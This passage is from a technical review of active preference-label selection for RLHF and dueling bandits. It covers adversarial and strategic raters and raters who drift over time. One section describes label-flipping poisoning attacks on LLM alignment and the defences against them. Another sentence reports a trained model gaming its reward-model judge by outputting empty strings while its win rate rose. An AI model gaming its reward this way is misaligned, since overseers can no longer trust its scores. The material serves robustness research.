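In November 2026, Singhal and colleagues published a method that first decides whether to ask the judge for a label. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward models votes for the best one. If the votes are split, the algorithm sends a pair of responses to the judge, and if they mostly agree, the reward models supply the label. The threshold for agreement adapts to each batch of prompts. The algorithm also discards nearly tied pairs, for which the reward models' average predicted probability that one response is better falls roughly between 29% and 71%.

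The judge was another reward model, which always gives the same answer to the same question. The following scores are from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses with fixed reference responses and corrects for the advantage of longer ones. The number of labels requested from the judge is in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
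| Random pairs | 8.8% (64,000) | 12.9% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| SEA, an earlier active method | 11.5% (45,300) | 14.2% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 11.7% (27,300) | 15.3% (31,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO thus needed less than half as many labels as random selection and about a third fewer than SEA. The scores for random pairs, and all scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, come from single runs. Singhal and colleagues do not claim a clear winner on the smallest model. On a different test, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0% before training, 17.2% after training with AERO and 17.7% after training with random pairs. These differences were within the margin of error.

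Some of AERO's saving comes from also training the language model on the prompts it doesn't ask about, using labels from its own reward models, while the random method has the judge label every prompt. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, which Werner and colleagues found to be more valuable than active learning when labels are scarce. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a control that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate at every budget they compared and did better overall in each of three paired runs, so choosing the disputed prompts does seem to help, at least with this judge.

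AERO also needs more computation. Its three runs with the smallest model took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for random pairs, mostly because the model had to generate ten times as many responses.

### Why the results differ

The two studies with the most opposed conclusions both favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, but one difference between them is where the responses came from. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a very strong model with one from a very weak model, a contrast that random selection often missed. Oh and colleagues used a single model to write all the responses. They suggest that a model's own current responses are already so informative that training on random pairs works nearly as well as training on chosen ones. They did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit the other 2026 studies well. Asghari and colleagues and Singhal and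 colleagues also used responses from the model being trained, and both groups report gains from active selection.

The quality of the uncertainty estimates is a more promising explanation. A gap in implicit reward reflects the model's estimate of which response is better, but not how reliable that estimate is. The two successful methods that used a model's own responses relied on ensembles and took steps to keep the members different from one another. Gleave and Irving had identified too little difference between members as the likely weakness of their own ensemble. Even so, when Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 labels that their reward models had supplied on prompts with little disagreement, the judge contradicted 23.6% of them. A rule that requests labels only where the ensemble disagrees will miss errors that its members share.

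Ambiguous pairs cause a different problem. Gleave and Irving think that choosing the least certain comparisons failed because people themselves were divided on many of them, so the labels were close to random. A judge that always gives the same answer avoids this problem, since it gives even a near-tie a definite label. AERO used such a judge, which may be why its filter against near-ties made only a modest difference. The filter could matter more with human raters.

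Rules that favour large predicted gaps are instead vulnerable to mislabelled pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would make 5% of answers wrong even on the clearest comparisons. If the model is right about 95% of the pairs with a large predicted gap, half of the labels that contradict it come from its own mistakes and half from the rater's. These labels have the greatest weight in training, so the model would learn as many errors as corrections. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 about 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, and a reward model with a fixed score makes no random errors.

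The studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving counted correct predictions of human preferences, while most later studies measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses. In several of these later studies, the same judge supplied the labels and graded the results. In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with a reward model as judge, and by step 500 the trained model answered all 16 sample prompts with an empty string while its win rate was above 70%. A selection rule could improve such a score by helping the model exploit the judge faster.

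### What simulated labels leave untested

The simulated rater in the study by Asghari and colleagues satisfies all four premises of the theory. It draws every answer independently, the higher-scoring response always has a better than even chance of winning, its scores never change, and its accuracy depends only on the two responses being compared. The fixed reward model in AERO also satisfies them, because it makes no errors when judged by its own scores. The experiments therefore show that active selection can save labels when the premises hold and the algorithm can estimate its uncertainty reasonably well, but they cannot show whether it still does so when people are tired, inconsistent or wrong in the same way every time.

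A simulated rater may also have different preferences from people. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared AI-derived scores with human choices on about 5,200 pairs and found that they agreed on 68%. On the pairs where they disagreed, models trained on the AI labels performed better than models trained on the human ones, so the disagreements were not simply AI mistakes. But a rule tuned to find the most informative questions about an AI judge's preferences may not pick the most informative questions about people's preferences.

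Studies that use recorded human labels avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. Zhao and Jun found a benefit, while Gleave and Irving did not. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a faster way to track a reward model's uncertainty and tested it on simulated control tasks rather than language. With recorded labels from crowd workers, none of their active methods beat its random counterpart.

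Recorded labels cover only responses that someone has already compared, so they cannot be used to judge new responses from a model. For this reason, *ActiveDPO* (2025), a study of active selection for summaries and long answers, trained a reward model on human labels and used it to judge the new responses. Recorded labels also cannot show how active selection affects raters. The original raters saw whatever mixture of easy and hard pairs the dataset contained, whereas a rater working for an active algorithm might see mostly hard pairs, and take longer over each or judge them less carefully.

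Christiano and colleagues put actively chosen questions to human raters in 2017, but had no comparison group with randomly chosen questions. Their results give some idea of how far human raters can fall short of simulated ones. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suggested that the gap might be due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on some parts of the game.

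None of the 2026 studies asked live raters the questions it selected. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy or real human feedback to future work, and Melikidze and colleagues plan an interface for human annotation. A basic trial would have to randomly assign raters to actively selected or random pairs, pay both groups for the same number of hours, and test the resulting reward models on fresh human judgments of randomly drawn pairs. At a dollar a label, 5,000 labels per group would cost $10,000 in total, excluding the test set.

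## Answers corrupted by an adversary

The simulated raters in those experiments made random errors or none. Someone who wants an AI system to favour a product or a political view would deliberately give wrong answers where they do the most damage. Models of such an adversary limit how many answers can be wrong but don't assign probabilities to errors. A method must then succeed no matter which answers are wrong.

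### The Rényi–Ulam game

In what is now called the Rényi–Ulam game, someone thinks of a number between one and a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it, but may lie once or twice. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) recounts the problem Ulam posed, which is how many questions it takes to find the number.

If the answerer may lie up to L times, the questioner can ask every question 2L + 1 times and take the majority answer. Finding one of 1,024 replies despite one lie would then take 30 questions, but a counting argument suggests that far fewer might be enough. With q questions and at most one lie, each target can produce q + 1 patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for each question where the answerer could lie. Two targets can't share a pattern, and there are only 2^q patterns, so n targets require n(q + 1) to be at most 2^q. Pelc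 proved that when n is even, the smallest q that satisfies this is also sufficient, according to *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023). With at most one lie, 1,024 replies therefore take 14 questions and Ulam's million numbers take 25, only four and five more than without lies.

For 16 numbers, the formula gives seven questions, an exact fit because 16 × 8 = 2⁷. The mathematics website Theorem of the Day shows a strategy for this case in which the first four answers, once corrected, are the number's binary digits. The other three questions can check those digits, for example by asking whether the sum of digits 1, 2 and 3 is odd, then the same for digits 1, 2 and 4, and for digits 1, 3 and 4. If all three answers conflict with the stated digits, the lie was about digit 1, the only digit in all three sums. If only one of them conflicts,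 that answer was the lie.

These seven questions don't depend on the answers. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher* notes that choosing fixed questions for this game is the same problem as constructing an error-correcting code.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) recount in *The entropy of lies* that searching n items with L lies takes roughly log₂ n + L log₂ log₂ n questions. For 1,024 replies and three lies, this is about 20 questions, compared with 70 for asking each of the 10 binary search questions seven times. The formula is only a leading-order estimate, and the counting argument shows that at least 21 questions are necessary. The formula also holds when every question is whether the target comes before some point, which raters can answer by judging a single reply.

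The saving is possible because a lie can be detected from the later answers. In the first example of a failed binary search, the target was reply 300 and the rater wrongly accepted reply 512. All nine later answers were "unacceptable", which moved the search back towards 512. If the target were a random reply in the upper half, nine such answers in a row would have a probability of 1 in 512. The strategy of Dagan and colleagues checks for such runs. After finding one, it repeats the original question 2L + 1 times, and if the first answer was a lie, it restarts from that point.

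The questioner doesn't need to know L. *Robust and adaptive search* (2017) gives a strategy that takes at most (1 + 1/c) log₂ n + (2c + 2)L questions, where c is a whole number the questioner chooses to set how often the search double-checks. For 1,024 replies, this limit is 20 + 4L with c = 1 and 12 + 12L with c = 5. Checking more often, by choosing a smaller c, therefore raises the limit when nobody lies but adds fewer questions for each lie.

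### Lies as a share of the answers

A fixed number of lies is a poor model of a long project, where more questions mean more opportunities to lie. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, instead let the answerer lie on a share r of the questions. They found that the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n if r is below a threshold, and can't win at all if r is above it. The threshold depends on the rules:

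| Rule | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| The answerer sees all the questions before answering, and the limit applies to the total | 1/4 |
| The questioner adapts to the answers, and the limit applies to the total | 1/3 |
| The questioner adapts to the answers, and the limit applies at every moment | 1/2 |

To see where these numbers come from, suppose that the true answers for two candidates differ on D of the q questions. The answerer can give the first candidate's true answers on half of these questions and the second's on the rest. Exactly D/2 answers are then lies whichever candidate is the target, so the questioner cannot tell the two candidates apart.

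When the q questions are fixed and there are many candidates, even a perfectly balanced question separates only about half of all pairs of candidates, so some pair differs on at most about q/2 questions. The answerer can find this pair because it sees all the questions first, and it can keep the two candidates indistinguishable with about q/4 lies.

An adaptive questioner can narrow the candidates to a few and use the remaining questions to tell them apart. But when three candidates are left, any question separates at most one of them from the other two. If the answerer gives the answer that is true for those two, it counts as a lie against only the third. Over q questions, the lies against all three then add up to at most q, and the answerer can keep at least two candidates at no more than q/3 lies each.

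Under both of these rules, the answerer can save lies for when they matter most. Requiring the share of lies to stay at or below r after every answer prevents this. If r is below one half, the first two answers must be true, since a single lie would make up at least half of them. Later, the questioner can reach a correct verdict on a question by repeating it until the permitted lies are too few to form a majority of the replies. After t earlier answers, this takes slightly more than rt/(½ − r) repeats. For r = ¼, each new verdict then needs about as many answers as all the earlier ones together, and ten verdicts take 342. Faster strategies exist, but this one shows why any share below one half is tolerable. If the limit of one quarter applied only to the total, the answerer could use all 85 permitted lies at the start of those 342 answers.

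Random errors have no such thresholds, because an error rate p below one half, such as 0.4, only raises the number of questions needed. If an adversary chooses which 40% of the answers are wrong, and only the total number of errors is limited, no number of questions is enough. The error rate of 0.28 estimated earlier for judgments about summaries lies between the first two thresholds, so if an adversary had chosen those errors, an adaptive search could still succeed with certainty, but a single batch of fixed questions could not.

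### Seven random errors and seven chosen ones

An adversary can also defeat a particular search with far fewer lies than these thresholds allow. In the earlier search, which repeats each question until one answer leads by seven votes, a rater with p = 0.25 makes an average of 35 errors, yet the search fails only about 0.5% of the time.

Suppose the target is reply 300 and the rater makes seven errors at random. Each error adds two answers to the search, the error itself and the correct answer that cancels it, so the search takes 84 answers instead of 70. It fails only if the first seven answers to one question are all wrong. For a rater who errs on one answer in twelve, the chance of this is less than one in a million.

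An adversary makes the first seven answers about reply 512 false and leaves all later answers true. The search moves to the upper half, receives 63 correct answers and ends at reply 513. It uses fewer answers than it did with random errors, and it calculates odds of 2,187 to 1 that each verdict is correct.

Probabilistic bisection is much harder to fool in this way because it never treats a question as settled. On a continuous scale with an assumed p of 0.25, the base-2 logarithm of the density at the target reaches about 30 after 63 correct answers and seven wrong ones, in any order. That is well above the 10 or so needed to single out one of 1,024 positions. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) proves that a related search, which also reweights candidates, always finds the target if the number of errors stays below a fixed fraction of the questions,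 however the errors are distributed.

### Why active selection gives each answer more leverage

Suppose a project labels all 1,024 replies once and picks the threshold that fits the labels best. To move the result from 300 to 513, an adversary has to flip at least 107 of the 213 labels in between. In ordinary binary search, flipping one of the ten answers does the same. Both attacks flip about 10% of the answers, but an adversary who can flip only a few can do far more damage to binary search, which asks fewer questions.

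The same is true of scoring rules. In the Bradley–Terry model with weighted features, flipping one answer changes the estimated score difference of that pair by roughly s², where s is again the standard error of the difference. In the earlier comparison of selection rules, s was 0.1 for the almost identical replies and 0.8 for the close trade-off, so a flip would change the estimates by about 0.01 and 0.6 respectively. D-optimal and G-optimal design favor pairs with large s because true answers about them are the most informative, but false answers about these pairs also distort the estimates the most.

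*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) recounts that a small amount of corruption can make standard methods eliminate the best option. These methods then collect no more evidence about that option, so they can't detect the mistake.

### Corruption budgets in dueling bandits

In dueling bandits, a learner shows users pairs of options and tries to keep regret low. Researchers usually limit an adversary to flipping at most C answers, where C is called the corruption budget. Ordinary random errors don't count towards C.

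*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) shows that standard algorithms can fail after an adversary flips on the order of (log T)/Δ answers, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the best option's chance of beating its closest rival, minus one half. If users prefer version A of a chatbot to version B 60% of the time, Δ is 0.1, and for a million rounds the formula gives about 140 flips, ignoring constants. A learner that shows only B from then on has a regret of nearly 100,000.

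Their own algorithm never eliminates an option, so it can always return to the best one. It also picks one of the two options in each comparison at random. This helps because, in each round, their adversary sees how every possible comparison would turn out and flips some of the results before the learner picks a pair. Many flips therefore affect comparisons the learner doesn't make.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to C. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and the adversary reverses one in three of A's wins. A then appears to win only 40% of the time, as it would if B were better and nobody were cheating. This uses 0.2 flips per round on average, so 100 flips last about 500 rounds, during which no learner can tell the two situations apart. Whichever versions the learner shows, its regrets in the two situations add up to 50, so its regret is at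 least 25 in one of them.

Agarwal and colleagues' upper bound contains a much larger corruption term, K²C/Δ for K options. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, reduce it to 2C by treating the two positions in a pair as separate players, each running an algorithm designed to withstand adversarial rewards. With ten options, gaps of 0.1, a million rounds and 100 flips, the older term is 100,000, ignoring constant factors, which is as much as the learner would lose by never showing the best option. Saha and Gaillard's bound, constants included, is about 6,130 without flips and 6,330 with them. Their bound applies to the average regret, while the older bound holds with high probability. Neither algorithm needs to know C.

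In their experiments, Saha and Gaillard flipped each answer at random, with a probability of 20% or 40%. Their algorithm did best in these tests, but the theorem is the only evidence that it withstands flips chosen to do harm.

*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) sets no budget and lets preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. The best achievable regret then grows as K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. But the model assumes the changing preferences are genuine and measures regret against them, so it does not protect a project whose answers are false.

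### An adversary who sees the question

A malicious rater sees the pair the learner has chosen before answering. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) objects that earlier models require the adversary to act without knowing the pair, and it studies attacks that occur after the learner has chosen. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) also let the adversary see the chosen pair, along with the true answer. The adversary then decides in each round whether to flip that answer, so it can avoid wasting flips.

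Di and colleagues respond by giving less weight to answers with high leverage. With x, θ, q and y as before (the difference in features, the weights, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first reply, and the answer), their estimate is the θ that solves

λθ + Σ w(q − y)x = 0,

where the sum runs over all answers so far and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. Each answer has the weight

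w = min(1, α/s).

Here s is the standard error of the pair's score difference when the learner asked about it, calculated with a modified information matrix M. The matrix now multiplies each comparison by its weight w and replaces q(1 − q) with its smallest possible value, κ. If the adversary may flip C answers and there are d features, Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ).

If score differences are at most 2, κ is about 0.1. With d = 10 and C = 100, α is then 0.1. An answer about a pair with s = 0.05 has full weight, one with s = 0.5 has a weight of 0.2, and one with s = 2 has a weight of 0.05.

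One flip changes the sum in the equation by wx. Measured against the uncertainty in M, this change has size ws, which is at most α for any question, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting for the most informative ones. All C flips together contribute at most αC = √(d/κ), or 10 in the example, which is no more than random errors already contribute.

The resulting regret is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/κ. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general. An example shows why the second term is dC and not C. Suppose one of d options is better than the rest, which are all equal, and the adversary flips answers only when the learner tests the good option, making it look like the others. The learner has to test the good option on the order of C times to exhaust the adversary's budget. Since it doesn't know which option is good, it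 has to test all d of them that often. An adversary who must act before the learner chooses needs more flips to hide the good option, because it has to flip answers in every round.

For 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the bound develops as follows, if the loss in a round is at most about 1:

| Flipped answers | Share of all answers | d√T | dC | Bound as a share of the maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
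| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 500 | 5% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 60% |
| 900 | 9% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 100% |

With 900 or more flips, the bound gives no guarantee, because it is at least as large as the loss from doing as badly as possible in every round. The factor 1/κ, about 10 in this example, means that fewer flips are enough to make the bound useless. For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues' second algorithm removes this factor from the term that grows with √T. The factor remains in the corruption term because the adversary can save its flips for pairs with a clear favourite.

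Collecting more answers doesn't help if the adversary controls a fixed share of them, because C then grows in proportion to T. The bound guarantees nothing if that share is above about 1/d, which is one false answer in 4,096 for the small LLaMA model mentioned earlier, with its 4,096 features. Even without an adversary, d√T for this model is smaller than T only after about 17 million comparisons.

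### What the discount costs

The algorithm of Di and colleagues needs a value for C, the number of answers an adversary will flip. Nobody knows this number in advance, so the user has to choose a tolerance. Regret is of order d√T plus d times the tolerance if the true number stays below the tolerance, but the guarantee no longer holds above that.

Tolerating √T flips does not change the regret's order of magnitude, because the two terms are then equal. That covers 100 flips in 10,000 rounds (1%), but only 1,000 flips in a million rounds (0.1%). Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with near-optimal regret in the absence of corruption cannot keep its regret growing more slowly than T when the number of flips is many times √T. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for a simpler algorithm, whose more robust settings lead to higher regret even when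 nobody tampers with the answers.

Tolerating corruption is expensive because it discounts the answers that active selection is designed to collect. Raising the tolerance in the example from 100 to 1,000 lowers α to 0.01. An answer about a pair with s = 0.5 then has a weight of 0.02, so 50 of them provide as much information as one answer with full weight. If each costs a dollar, the project pays $50 for information that an honest rater would have supplied for $1. Uncertain pairs are still worth more than well-understood ones, but the value of an answer now grows in proportion to s instead of s².

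### Malicious raters in RLHF

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an annotator who can change the preference labels, but not the prompts or responses, as arguably the most realistic threat to RLHF. Earlier experiments it reviews found that such attacks work and that existing defences provide limited protection. The paper shows that an attacker who plans carefully can achieve the same effect as a given malicious dataset with fewer flipped labels, so a low number of false labels offers little reassurance.

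Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They study a simplified model in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its features. Flipping a label then changes the gradient used for each training update by a fixed amount proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. A developer can calculate this amount for every comparison before training, without knowing which labels are false.

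If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the defence removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect. A softer version keeps them but lowers their weight. Most of the removed comparisons may be honest, so the defence also changes the result when there is no attack.

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K = 100. In units of DPO's penalty parameter, the 100 largest effects average 1.5 and the next largest is 1. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 100 × 1.5/10,000 = 0.015. Trimming lowers this limit to 100 × 1/9,900, or about 0.010, but it also removes honest data. It therefore improves the worst case only if losing that data shifts the gradient by less than about 0.005. Yang and colleagues' general formula allows this second shift to be up to 0.025, so their guarantee with trimming is 0.035 in total, which is weaker than the 0.015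 limit without it. They say that the theorem does not rank methods. In their experiments on three public preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

This defence doesn't fit well with active selection. Muldrew and colleagues, and later Melikidze and colleagues, found that DPO benefits from pairs with a strong contrast, but the defence removes pairs whose features differ greatly. Also, if an algorithm has already chosen only high-impact pairs, those left after trimming are nearly as dangerous as those removed.

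### Strategic raters

A rater may also misreport preferences to make the system reflect their own views, without wanting to do harm. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how to train a model that best serves, on average, a group of raters with different values. They prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

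A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with 20 raters, the worst-case result of a strategyproof method is at most one twentieth as good for the group as the best possible one. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, by which such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two outcomes.

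A proposed compromise estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give weights for caution of 1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2. If the last rater reports 50 instead, the average rises from 1.4 to 11, but the median stays at 1.3. The method also evaluates each possible model under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

Under an additional assumption about which models are available, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. For k raters and d features, the loss to the group is of order √(d/k) + c·k√(d/n), where c depends on which comparisons the raters saw. If c is 1, the two terms are 0.5 and 1.4 for 20 raters, five features and 1,000 comparisons per rater. Reducing the second term to 0.14 takes 100,000 comparisons per rater, or two million in total.

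The limit on what a rater can gain by misreporting also depends on how well that rater's comparisons cover all the features. An active algorithm stops querying features it classifies as settled, leaving gaps in that coverage. Choosing questions to save labels may therefore give raters more reason to misreport.

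## Raters whose standards or accuracy change over time

Honest raters can also give conflicting answers. A rater may become stricter over the months, get tired during the day, or judge a reply differently because of the one before it.

If a rater's standard changes, their old answers are evidence about a threshold they no longer use. For example, a rater who used to reject every reply from 300 onwards may now accept replies up to 399.

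If only the error probability changes, through fatigue or practice, the old answers still concern the right threshold, but a questioner who assumes the probability is constant gives some of them too much weight and others too little. Suppose p is 0.1 in the morning and 0.3 in the afternoon. A questioner who knows this gains an average of 0.325 bits per answer, while one who uses the average value of 0.2 all day gains 0.278.

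An answer can also depend on the questions just before it. Contrast makes a slightly reckless reply seem cautious after a very reckless one, while anchoring pulls each judgment towards the previous one. In an adaptive search, the algorithm sets the order of the questions. A search that starts at reply 512 and works down towards a threshold at 300 shows the rater mostly reckless replies. Contrast would then make the rater too lenient, and the search would end above 300.

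### Recovery after a shift

Suppose a questioner knows that the first unacceptable reply is either number 300 or number 400, and keeps asking about replies in between. With p = 0.25, each answer multiplies or divides the odds in favor of 300 by three. If the threshold is 300, "unacceptable" leads by an average of 20 after 40 answers, and a lead of 20 makes the odds 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one.

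If the rater's threshold now moves to 400, three quarters of the new verdicts are "acceptable" and the lead shrinks by an average of half a vote per answer. Returning to even odds takes about 40 more answers, as many as it took to build the lead. If the rater had given 200 answers under the old standard, it would take about 200 more. The more evidence a search has gathered for the old threshold, the longer it therefore takes to recover from a change.

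The change is obvious much earlier from the recent answers alone. About 15 of the first 20 answers after the shift contradict the old threshold. If nothing had changed, the chance of so many contradictions would be less than one in 200,000. The Bayesian search responds slowly because its model assumes the threshold has always been 300 or always been 400, and so gives no probability to a change from 300 to 400.

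A simple remedy is to let some probability leak between the candidates. After each answer, the questioner moves a small share of each candidate's probability to the other. With a leak of 1%, a candidate that has fallen to 0.1% goes back up to about 1.1%, so it can never fall too far behind. The table shows what this does for p = 0.25:

| Leak per answer | Highest odds | Answers to return to even odds | Time spent favouring the wrong threshold if nothing changes |
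|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 40 after a lead of 20, 200 after a lead of 100 | falls to zero |
| 0.1% | about 670 to 1 | 11 | about 0.2% |
| 1% | about 66 to 1 | 7 | about 1.5% |

The last column shows one drawback of the leak. A search on a fixed target eventually stops making mistakes if there is no leak, but with a leak a short run of wrong answers can always mislead it again. The leak also limits how confident the questioner can be. The earlier rule that stops at a lead of seven needs odds of 2,187 to one, which neither leak in the table allows.

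A small leak is usually enough. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% makes recovery take only about four more answers, but makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer.

### Learning a structure that changes

*Interactive Learning of a Dynamic Structure* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to thresholds, rankings and other structures with many candidates. In each round, the learner proposes a candidate, and the rater either accepts it or points out a mistake. For a threshold, the rater points out a mistake by saying whether the proposal is too high or too low. The feedback is wrong with probability p. The learner tries to make few wrong proposals over R rounds, during which the target changes at most B times.

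If the target can move to at most D other candidates at each change, the expected number of wrong proposals is at most

(log₂ n + B log₂ D + R × H(B/R)) / I(p).

The three terms measure the information needed to find where the target starts, where it goes at each change, and when the changes happen. With 1,024 possible thresholds, p = 0.25 and five changes in 1,000 rounds, the terms are 10, 5 and 45 bits if the threshold moves only to a neighbouring position. The bound is then about 320 wrong proposals, compared with 53 for a fixed threshold. Most of the increase comes from not knowing when the changes happen. If the threshold can jump anywhere, the bound is about 560.

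A rater may also switch back and forth between a few standards, for example a strict one and a lenient one. With two unknown standards and five switches, the bound is about 380. This is lower than the bound for arbitrary jumps because the learner doesn't have to find each standard again.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid the extra wrong proposals that come from not knowing when the target moves. *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin, 2022) proved that it can't in the worst case. The paper's algorithm reweights the candidates after each answer, then moves a share b of each candidate's weight to the candidates it could change into. If the target never moves, this leak adds R log₂(1/(1 − b)) bits to the bound over R rounds. With p = 0.25 and 1,000 rounds, that raises the bound by about 77 wrong proposals when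 b is 1%, and by about 8 when b is 0.1%.

### Regret when preferences change

In dueling bandits, the learner has to keep showing good options while users' preferences change. Saha and colleagues' bound for arbitrary preferences compares the learner with the single option that does best over the whole period, which is a weak test if tastes change. Suppose users prefer version A of a chatbot to version B 60% of the time in the first half of a million rounds, and 40% in the second half. The versions tie overall, so a learner that always shows A has no regret by this measure. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round. The same learner's dynamic regret is 0.1 per round in the second half, or 50,000 in total.

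Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved that the best achievable dynamic regret grows as √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for K options, T rounds and S switches in preferences. Starting afresh after each switch would give the same rate, because there are about S stretches of T/S rounds, each with a regret of about √(KT/S). For ten options, a million rounds and ten switches, this is 10,000, compared with about 3,200 if preferences never change. Their algorithm achieves this rate only if S is given beforehand. Otherwise, its bound is S√(KT), or about 32,000. The algorithm also uses a leak, adding a small share of the total weight to every option after each round.

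Counting switches makes little sense if preferences change slightly in every round. For gradual change, Saha and Gupta use the total variation V, which takes the largest change in any pair's preference probability between consecutive rounds and sums it over all rounds. If the share of users who prefer A to B falls steadily from 60% to 40% over a million rounds, and no other pair changes faster, V is only 0.2. The best achievable regret grows as (VK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is about 12,600 in this example with ten options.

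The cube root comes from choosing how many recent answers to average. Averaging the last w answers gives a random error proportional to 1/√w and an error from drift proportional to w times the speed of the drift. The best w makes the two errors about equal, and each is then proportional to the cube root of the speed.

Not knowing the number of switches may matter less than these bounds suggest. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) achieves the optimal rate without knowing this number, but its learner observes a numerical loss in each round instead of a comparison.

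For comparisons, Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, count only the changes that force a learner to react. A swap in rank between two bad options, for example, doesn't affect a learner that shows neither. With K options, a significant shift occurs once every option has had a regret of at least √(K × length) over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift. Without knowing the number of significant shifts, L, their algorithm has a regret of order √(KLT) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Buening and Saha had earlier proved a similar bound with K in place of √K.

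Both results require the options to have an order in each round. The preference between two options must be stronger the further apart they are in that order, but no stronger than the sum of the preferences between neighboring options along the way. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies these conditions.

### Changes that no algorithm can follow

Suk and Agarwal show that without those conditions, learning can be impossible even if one option is always safe. In their example, option 1 always beats option 3 and option 2 is almost tied with both, but a coin flip before each round decides whether to reverse all these preferences. Option 2 is safe because it is never more than slightly worse than the best option. Because the coin flips make every comparison come out 50–50, however, the answers contain no information about which option is safe. Every algorithm has regret of at least T/8 in some version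 of this example.

A rater's standard can also change too quickly for a search to follow. In the two-threshold example, a search with a leak needs about seven to eleven answers to detect a shift, so it cannot follow a threshold that moves every ten answers. The bound for switching preferences likewise guarantees nothing once √(SKT) is as large as T, which happens with ten options if preferences switch every ten rounds. Asking more questions per day can help if the standard drifts over months, because the answers are then more recent, but it doesn't help if the standard changes every few questions.

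### Telling a change in the rater from a change in the questions

An adaptive search can make an alert rater look tired, because the logistic rater's answers become less consistent as the search closes in on the threshold, even if the rater stays as careful as at the start. If a rater instead improves with practice while the questions get harder, the error rate may stay level and hide both changes.

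Repeating earlier questions separates a decline in the rater's accuracy from an increase in difficulty, because the same reply is as hard to judge the second time as the first. Suppose the rater's error probability p is 0.1 for a set of replies early in the project. If errors are independent, the first and second verdicts agree 82% of the time when p stays the same, and 66% of the time when fatigue has raised p to 0.3.

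The direction of the changes also helps distinguish fatigue from a stricter standard. If half of the replies are acceptable, fatigue changes "acceptable" to "unacceptable" about as often as the reverse, while a stricter standard mostly changes "acceptable" to "unacceptable". To check for contrast or anchoring, the questioner can show the same reply once after a reckless reply and once after a cautious one.

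The questioner should choose the repeats and their positions at random. Repeating only the questions whose answers looked wrong would exaggerate the instability, because many of those answers were mistakes and the second answer would differ even if the rater had not changed. Some repeats should follow soon after the original, to measure ordinary inconsistency before any drift. Reliably telling 82% agreement from 66% takes about 115 repeats at each interval, or about $230 in total at a dollar per answer.

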